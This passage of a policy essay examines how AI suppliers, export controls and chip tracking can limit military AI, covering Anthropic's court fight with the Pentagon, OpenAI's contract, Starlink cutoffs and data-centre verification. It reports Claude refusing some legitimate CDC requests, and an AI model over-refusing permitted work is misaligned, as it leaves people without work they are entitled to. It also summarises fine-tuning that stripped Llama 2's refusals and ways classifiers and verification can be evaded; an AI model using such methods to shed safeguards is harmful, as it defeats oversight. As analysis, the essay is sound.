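Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. These refusals stay with the model wherever it runs and need no connection to the supplier. However, the model has only the information the user gives it, and a question such as "Which of these vehicles is a tank?" can be worded the same way whether the answer goes into a report or to a drone. Refusals can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners had to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the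 Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and either block the ones they flag or refer them to a person. The supplier can update a classifier without retraining the model. But because forbidden requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier flags can be legitimate. Suppose a military sends a million requests a day, of which 100 break the supplier's terms, and a classifier flags 90 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. Each day it will flag 90 forbidden requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Unless the classifier blocks them all and interrupts the legitimate work, someone with a security clearance has to read them.

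Whether a supplier can use classifiers depends on where its model runs. If the model runs in the supplier's own cloud, the supplier can run classifiers, monitor patterns of use and cut off an account. On a customer's classified network, the supplier can do these things only if the customer allows it, and it can't do any of them on a weapon that has to work without a radio link.

Some suppliers send staff with security clearances to work alongside the customer. These staff may learn what a request is for, which a classifier can't detect. But the government grants their clearances and decides what they see, and secrecy rules may prevent them from telling their own managers about a breach.

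The supplier's last resort is to withdraw the service. If the supplier hosts the model, this works immediately, but it stops the permitted uses along with the forbidden one, possibly in the middle of an operation. If the customer has its own copy, withdrawal stops only updates and technical help.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Neither restriction prevented officers from using Claude to help choose targets, as long as people made the decisions.

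In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI permits kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

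On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule, ordering the department in a memorandum on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Suppliers could then no longer negotiate prohibitions beyond those already in law.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

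Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The Pentagon issued the formal designations in March under two laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its appeal brief. Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review its use against a supplier. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

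Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons for the designation in a memorandum. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited a case in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Press reports linked the case to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

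### Two courts, two results

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

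Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The possibility of a supply-chain risk came up only after the dispute had reached the press, and Michael complained in his memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage under section 3252. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

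The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. In his view, it did so because the company had refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about the "deeply sobering prospect" that AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

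Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that the word refers to deliberately deceptive acts, not to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

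The two rulings can coexist because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors avoid all business with the company.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on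 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

### Could Anthropic enforce its terms?

Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not control how the military uses Claude, as Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, reported. The two courts gave this different weight:

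| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic reach a model that the Pentagon already uses? | No. It cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the Pentagon's requests | The majority did not need to find that it could |
| Can it influence later versions? | Other suppliers could tamper with updates too, and the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to use it | Yes, through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" |
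| What does the law require? | A risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary | A risk that any person manipulates the product so as to deny its function |

Lin called the restrictions on the model already in use a "purely contractual limit". The evidence before her showed that Claude Gov included a program that scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it.

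The majority is right that a developer can change the next version of its model. Anthropic could train a future Claude to refuse more military requests, and the Pentagon's tests might miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. But every company that trains a model for the military poses the same risk, including those that accept "any lawful use". In Lin's court, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

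Neither ruling helps a supplier enforce a restriction against a military that rejects it. Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon buy from someone else, and the D.C. Circuit's also lets it exclude the supplier from other companies' military work. Before Lin's first order, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted it with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, criticizes the appeals ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. That uncertainty alone may deter some of them from asking for restrictions.

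### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also publishes part of the contract, whose wording is considerably less absolute than this list.

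The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from controlling an autonomous weapon by itself "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction does not apply where no law, regulation or policy requires human control. The contract also cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing and review but does not ban them.

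OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. The contract cites the directive with its date, January 2023, in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control has no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

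An amendment of 2 March bars the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The clause on purchased data probably goes further than the law, because the government can often lawfully buy data that it would need a warrant to collect itself. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. The amendment did not change the sentence on weapons.

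Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was a competitor who had just lost the same customer, but the published text gives his criticism some support on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's better argument is that it hosts the models in the cloud, controls its classifiers and has security-cleared staff involved, whereas Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI could detect and block some breaches. However, it has not published any test of how many breaches its classifiers would catch, and it is unclear from the phrase "in the loop" whether its staff can stop anything.

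OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they would have to run on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model in the cloud could select targets and send them to a drone before launch, or during the flight while the link holds. Hosting the model in the cloud lets OpenAI see such use but doesn't prevent it.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is a problem for this design, because a company that can update classifiers and block requests during an operation has more power to stop the system from working than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted that power in OpenAI's case but called Anthropic's lesser power a security risk. This suggests that it cared more about who decides which uses are acceptable than about a supplier's technical ability to interfere.

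### Terms at xAI and Google

The news site Axios reported that Elon Musk's company xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. In April, *The Information* reported that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly contains a statement that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If so, the contract sets out an expectation but gives Google no means to enforce it. A year earlier, Google had dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

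These agreements weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the Pentagon could replace Claude with a model of similar ability. A restriction that every leading developer insisted on would be much harder to avoid. Even then, the government could threaten to force a developer to supply its model, as Hegseth did, or use a model it can run without any developer's permission.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

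Microsoft enforced its terms against a military customer in 2025, but only after journalists discovered the breach. In August the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. A review the company published in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking those terms.

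After the report, Microsoft opened a second review. Its investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, because the company's privacy commitments to customers prevented them from reading the unit's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

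Microsoft could withdraw the service because it hosted it, but hosting did not let the company see what its customer was storing. The privacy rule that attracts customers to a cloud service also keeps the provider from checking how they use it. The withdrawal may also have had little effect on the surveillance. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Nobody has published a measurement of what the unit lost.

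### Starlink in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the clearest evidence of what happens when a supplier cuts off an army, though the product involved, SpaceX's Starlink, is satellite internet rather than AI. Ukrainian forces depend on Starlink terminals to direct artillery and share drone video. SpaceX knows where each terminal is and can disable it or switch off coverage in an area.

In September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced near Kherson, Musk ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of the region, according to a Reuters investigation published in July 2025. At least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian officer said that drones lost their connection, artillery units had trouble aiming and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed. Ukraine recaptured the town later in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 SpaceX's president,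 Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had also taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. Ukrainian forces still kept putting terminals on some large drones and unmanned boats.

The restrictions of February 2026 targeted Russia, whose troops had obtained Starlink terminals through middlemen and begun mounting them on attack drones. SpaceX first disconnected terminals that moved faster than a set speed. SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry then introduced a list of approved terminals, and all others stopped working in Ukraine. Russian units along the front lost their connections. Between 11 and 15 February, Ukraine retook about 201 square kilometres, according to an AFP analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War. The institute linked the counterattacks to Russia's loss of Starlink.

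That is the closest thing to a measured effect in any of these cases, though it cannot be credited to the Starlink restriction alone, because Russia was also restricting Telegram, which its soldiers used for messaging, at about the same time. The list worked because SpaceX could identify each terminal, Russia had no comparable network to switch to, and the Ukrainian government wanted the restriction and could tell SpaceX which terminals were its own. A supplier of language models usually has none of these advantages.

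### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer. The developer can attach a licence that forbids military use, but it doesn't see who runs the model or for what purpose. It also can't cut off a user by closing an account, because it doesn't host the model. Any classifier it supplies is a separate program that the user can leave out.

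A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them by training it a little further on examples in which it complies. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. In their tests, the model then refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests.

In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, described a military chatbot they had built on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta's licence prohibited military use at the time, and the company called the use unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. Days after the chatbot was reported in the press, Meta began to allow US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. It is unclear how well the chatbot performed, and the researchers had trained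 it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, a small amount for such a model.

This problem arose earlier with image-recognition software, which the drone needs. Joseph Redmon, who created the widely used program YOLO, gave up computer vision research in 2020 because of its military uses and the threat to privacy, but anyone who had downloaded YOLO could keep using and improving it. A developer can decline to publish its next model, which matters if old ones fall behind quickly, but a program that already recognises trucks well enough will still work.

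### Should companies have this power?

AFPI, a policy institute close to the Trump administration, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In its view, a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. In the Kherson episode, for example, if the reporting is right, one businessman affected the course of a battle, and neither Ukraine's voters nor its allies could hold him to account. Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting raises a similar concern. He says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. Commanders could not sensibly depend on that arrangement during an attack.

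Anthropic agrees that the government, not a company, makes military decisions. It argues that a developer knows better than its customer where a model fails, and should be able to refuse to sell it for tasks it can't perform safely. Manufacturers of other equipment set operating limits too. Anthropic's objection to the phrase "any lawful use" also has merit, because the phrase protects people only where the law is clear. States still disagree about whether the law requires a person to approve each attack, so a supplier that accepts any lawful use leaves that question to the military's lawyers.

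The two sides are partly arguing about different powers. If a company states its restrictions before it signs, the government can refuse them and buy elsewhere, so the objection about accountability is fairly weak. The objection is strong when a company changes its terms or cuts off a service during an operation, because soldiers then have no time to adapt. Contracts could fix the restrictions in advance and require notice before withdrawal, except perhaps where the supplier has good evidence of a serious crime.

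Company terms are a poor substitute for a rule between states. They apply only to the company's own customers, and the company can abandon them when keeping them would lose it a contract or bring it into conflict with a new government. They also give a rival state no assurance. China could not infer from Anthropic's restriction that American forces had no autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon could use another model and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

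## Can export controls and chip tracking limit the spread?

Export controls can slow a state that wants to train large AI models, because training requires thousands of advanced chips that very few companies can make. They do little to stop a state from building the two-mode drone, whose targeting software can run on a small computer that schools buy for robotics classes. Governments can use export licences to control who can become a customer, while an AI supplier's terms bind only its own customers.

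### Two kinds of computer

Companies train the largest models in data centres full of specialised chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, so ten thousand chips need about 139 racks and 17 megawatts, not counting cooling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian drug company in six months. Those chips were worth at most $37,500 each on average.

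The drone needs a computer module like Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which fits in one hand. Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026) reports that Nvidia described the module as an inexpensive model for civilian robotics and machine vision.

| | Training a large model | Running a drone's targeting software |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Thousands of advanced chips | One small module |
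| Price | Up to $37,500 per chip in the Russian case | $249 for an Orin Nano kit when Nvidia cut the price in December 2024 |
| Power | About 17 megawatts for 10,000 Blackwell chips | 7 to 25 watts |
| Availability | Few makers; licences required for many countries | Ordinary electronics dealers; resellers where Nvidia doesn't sell |

At these prices, 10,000 advanced chips cost as much as 1.5 million of the small kits. A drone maker doesn't need a data centre to develop the software, since an engineer can use a single gaming graphics card to train a program that recognises vehicles.

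### Licences for advanced chips

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It mainly classifies chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training large models, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The main threshold for an advanced chip is 4,800, although some less powerful chips also need a licence. The drone's computer, an Orin Nano, has a TPP of about 270, and the controls exclude it by design.

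For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS repeated this conclusion in 2014.

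A new rule narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and the rule still applies if the owner changes the use of the chips after buying them. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

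The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American-owned customers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

Parts of the rule are easy to get round. The requirement depends on what the exporter knows, so a customer that hides its parent company may escape it. A Chinese developer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, though training one model across them would be slower. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what it does with the chips, so a Chinese hospital needs the same licence as a Chinese weapons laboratory.

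Smugglers evade export controls by shipping chips without a licence. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of the company's Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites a single smuggling case worth $2.5 billion, but nobody outside the trade knows the total. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US officials have hidden tracking devices in some shipments. However, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and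 Security (BIS) as so short of resources that stopping the trade has been almost impossible.

### Chips that report their location

A chip could instead help to show where it is. Most proposals favour a method in which a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It can't be on Hainan, China's southernmost large island, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

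A smuggler can delay a chip's answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Washington think tank IAPS, therefore considers this method harder to deceive than satellite positioning, though much less precise. IAPS also expects that manufacturers could add it to chips cheaply, through software alone. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key could have another device answer from the approved place while the chip works elsewhere.

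The most careful assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Of the several methods it compares, CSET prefers timed signals between chips and servers, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, so that the companies that sell the chips don't also check them. CSET expects such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible but "non-trivial" price. It also thinks the debate has paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

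Tracking a chip's location doesn't identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A military data centre may also have no internet connection, so its chips would not respond to location checks. That would be suspicious if they were supposed to be in a commercial data centre in Malaysia, but an inspector still wouldn't know where they had gone.

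The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported advanced chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and would accept periodic audits as sufficient. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the owner of smuggled chips can move them before a scheduled audit. The objection is sound, and American inspectors could visit Soviet missile bases at short notice for the same reason.

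The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the remark. Foster plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. That would turn a tracking device into a built-in limit under American control, and foreign buyers would have good reason to dislike that control.

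In early December, Congress was likely to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to its annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Missile lists, arms lists and end-use checks

Two older export regimes cover drones as weapons, whatever chips they contain. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries founded in 1987, has 35 members, including Russia and Türkiye but not China or Iran. Members have agreed to refuse almost all exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. They consider other drones with that range case by case. The regime was meant to stop the spread of systems that could deliver nuclear weapons, so its limits are based on range and payload. The Kargu-2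 is far below both limits, since it weighs about seven kilograms and flies about ten kilometres. In 2020 the United States stopped applying the near-automatic refusal to large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, has 42 members and covers a much wider range of goods. Its munitions list includes military drones of any size, and a second list covers civilian goods with military uses, including some long-endurance drones. Member governments would normally require a licence to export the two-mode drone. But each government decides for itself whether to grant one, and changes to the lists need consensus, which gives Russia a veto. China, Israel and Iran are not members. Neither regime sets a separate threshold for weapons that select their own targets, so a drone with the second mode needs the same licence as one without it.

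A government can attach conditions when it licenses a weapons export. The buyer usually signs an end-use certificate promising not to pass the weapons on, and some exporting governments send officials to check after delivery. American officials compare serial numbers with the buyer's inventory and look at how the weapons are stored. These checks can show that drones are still in the depot, but not which mode a drone was in when it attacked.

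*Digitizing Export Controls*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington research institute, describes tools that could go further. An exported product could be made to work only for people whose face, voice or thumbprint it recognises, and it could record data showing whether the buyer is complying with the licence. A thumbprint check on the drone would hinder a militia that captured it, but it would not stop an authorised operator from selecting the second mode. To detect that, the exporter would need the drone's records, and few armies at war would send those to a foreign government.

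### Nvidia computers in Russian weapons

Sanctions on Russia have tested whether governments can keep small electronic parts out of weapons. Since 2022 the United States, the European Union and their partners have banned most exports of such parts to Russia. Some American rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. These governments publish a joint list of 50 customs categories of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, with integrated circuits in the highest-priority group. Since March 2024 many EU exporters have had to include contract terms that forbid their customers to resell such goods to Russia.

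Foreign components still reach Russian weapons makers despite export controls. Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public database of foreign components found in Russian weapons. In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) searched the database after an update on 13 November 2026 and found 6,377 component records, nine of them for Nvidia products. The nine came from seven types of weapon, including the Lancet loitering munition, the Geran-2 attack drone and the V2U, a drone built to select its own targets.

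Jackson, a lawyer, rightly warns that these are records of components and not a count of weapons. One record could stand for a single drone or for thousands of the same model. The dated finds are more informative:

| Date published | Weapon | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | V2U attack drone | A Jetson Orin inside a Chinese-made minicomputer |
| 12 August 2026 | S-71 Monochrome cruise missile | A Jetson Orin module |
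| 24 August 2026 | Molniya drones, including the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July | Jetson Orin modules, which Nvidia identified from photographs |

The Zaporizhzhia drone is stronger evidence of autonomy than the missile because investigators also recovered the drone's object-recognition software, which was unencrypted and still readable, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the module in the missile may indicate the use of AI.

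Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the modules are not on sale there, but Russian buyers can get them through resale markets. Jackson cites customs data showing that about $17.6 million in Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong between August and December 2023. The figure includes other Nvidia products, and some shipments may have been legal. But if only a tenth of the money went on modules at $400 each, it would have bought 4,400, each enough for one drone.

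Another difficulty is that the American manufacturer of a chip module may never deal with the company that sells to the Russian military. The V2U drone's minicomputer, for example, is a Chinese company's product with an Nvidia module inside. Location checks would help very little, because the Chip Security Act covers only advanced chips and a module on a drone can run for its whole working life without connecting to the internet.

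Ukraine's intelligence service is more hopeful. It says two years of data show that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own, and it wants tighter sanctions. Tighter sanctions may well make the parts scarcer and more expensive. But even if smuggling tripled the price of the $249 kit, the kit would cost less than $750, and Chinese companies sell other processors that can recognise a truck. The same intelligence update lists a Chinese camera from another Russian drone. Western governments cannot control Chinese companies' sales unless China cooperates.

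### Checking what a data centre does

Large data centres are a better target for verification, because states could do more there than refuse to sell chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the American institute RAND and elsewhere, sets out how rival states could check one another's use of them. An inspector has two tasks: to confirm that the computing a state declares is what it claims to be, and to make sure that there isn't any more. The paper proposes six "layers" of evidence, each largely independent of the others:

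| Layer | What it measures | Who holds the equipment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Traces of what each chip ran | The data centre's owner | The other side may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Data that pass between chips | The owner, with devices that both sides have vetted | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power use and other physical signs | The owner's site, plus a small separate computing centre that both sides trust | Nobody has built the trusted centres |
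| Whistleblowers | What employees know | No equipment needed | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | No equipment needed | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted signals | Each state's own agencies | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The sensor layer works like an audit. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The owner declares what work the chips did, and inspectors rerun random samples of it in the trusted computing centre to see whether they get the same results. Power meters show whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. If the inspectors confirm 6.8 million chip-hours, only 400,000 remain unexplained, so a forbidden training run that needs 5 million could not have taken place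 there that month.

But it could have taken place across 13 such centres, each with 400,000 unexplained hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a separate 2024 survey by Scher and Thiergart, describes training spread over many sites as a serious problem and suggests that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. One remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers but not the much larger volume of data that training requires.

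A hidden data centre is harder to deal with. Satellites might show its construction or cooling equipment, and a sharp rise in electricity use might reveal it, but 17 megawatts is not much for heavy industry, since an aluminium smelter can use several hundred. The survey therefore recommends that inspectors follow the chips instead of searching for buildings. Only a few factories make them, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and investigate any that later disappear. Smuggling threatens this method too, since chips already missing from the records could fill a secret site. Employees may be the best source of information about such a site, because building and running one takes many people.

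Much of this doesn't exist yet. The RAND paper considers whistleblower programmes and interviews nearly ready, but says a determined state could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The survey says most of the methods it covers need years of development, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. A secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and checks what the chip does might take less than two years to design and test. It can be fitted to existing hardware, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

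### Which military uses this would cover

This kind of monitoring would cover the training of a very large model for military use, and probably a service that runs such a model for a whole army on thousands of chips. The RAND paper sets its lower limit at thousands of chips running for several months, and includes military limits among the rules that inspectors could check. For instance, states might agree to test every new large model for its ability to plan cyberattacks before any armed force receives it.

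It would not cover the two-mode drone, because training and running its target recogniser both fall far below the limit. Nor would it cover a decision-support system that runs on a few servers in a headquarters, which are enough to run many open-weight models. It also would not cover a finished model that a state copies out of a monitored data centre, unless inspectors could prevent the copying. So the best-developed proposals for verifying AI largely leave out the uses that diplomats in Geneva have argued about most, which are selecting targets and deciding to attack.

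### Buying time or strengthening a rival's industry

Supporters of chip controls argue that a state with fewer advanced chips will train its largest models later, giving its rivals time to improve their defences or negotiate. Opponents reply that a state that can't buy chips will learn to make them, and the exporter will then have neither sales nor leverage.

American policy towards the H200, a newer relative of the H100, offers some evidence on both claims. The United States allows sales of the H200 to China case by case. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term, which implies that withholding the chips had held them back. They also find that the sales don't appear to have changed China's effort to replace American technology with its own. If so, relaxing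 the controls now gives up some of the delay without slowing the rival industry. The opponents could still be partly right, because the earlier controls may have convinced China that it needed its own chips, and selling it a few more would not undo that.

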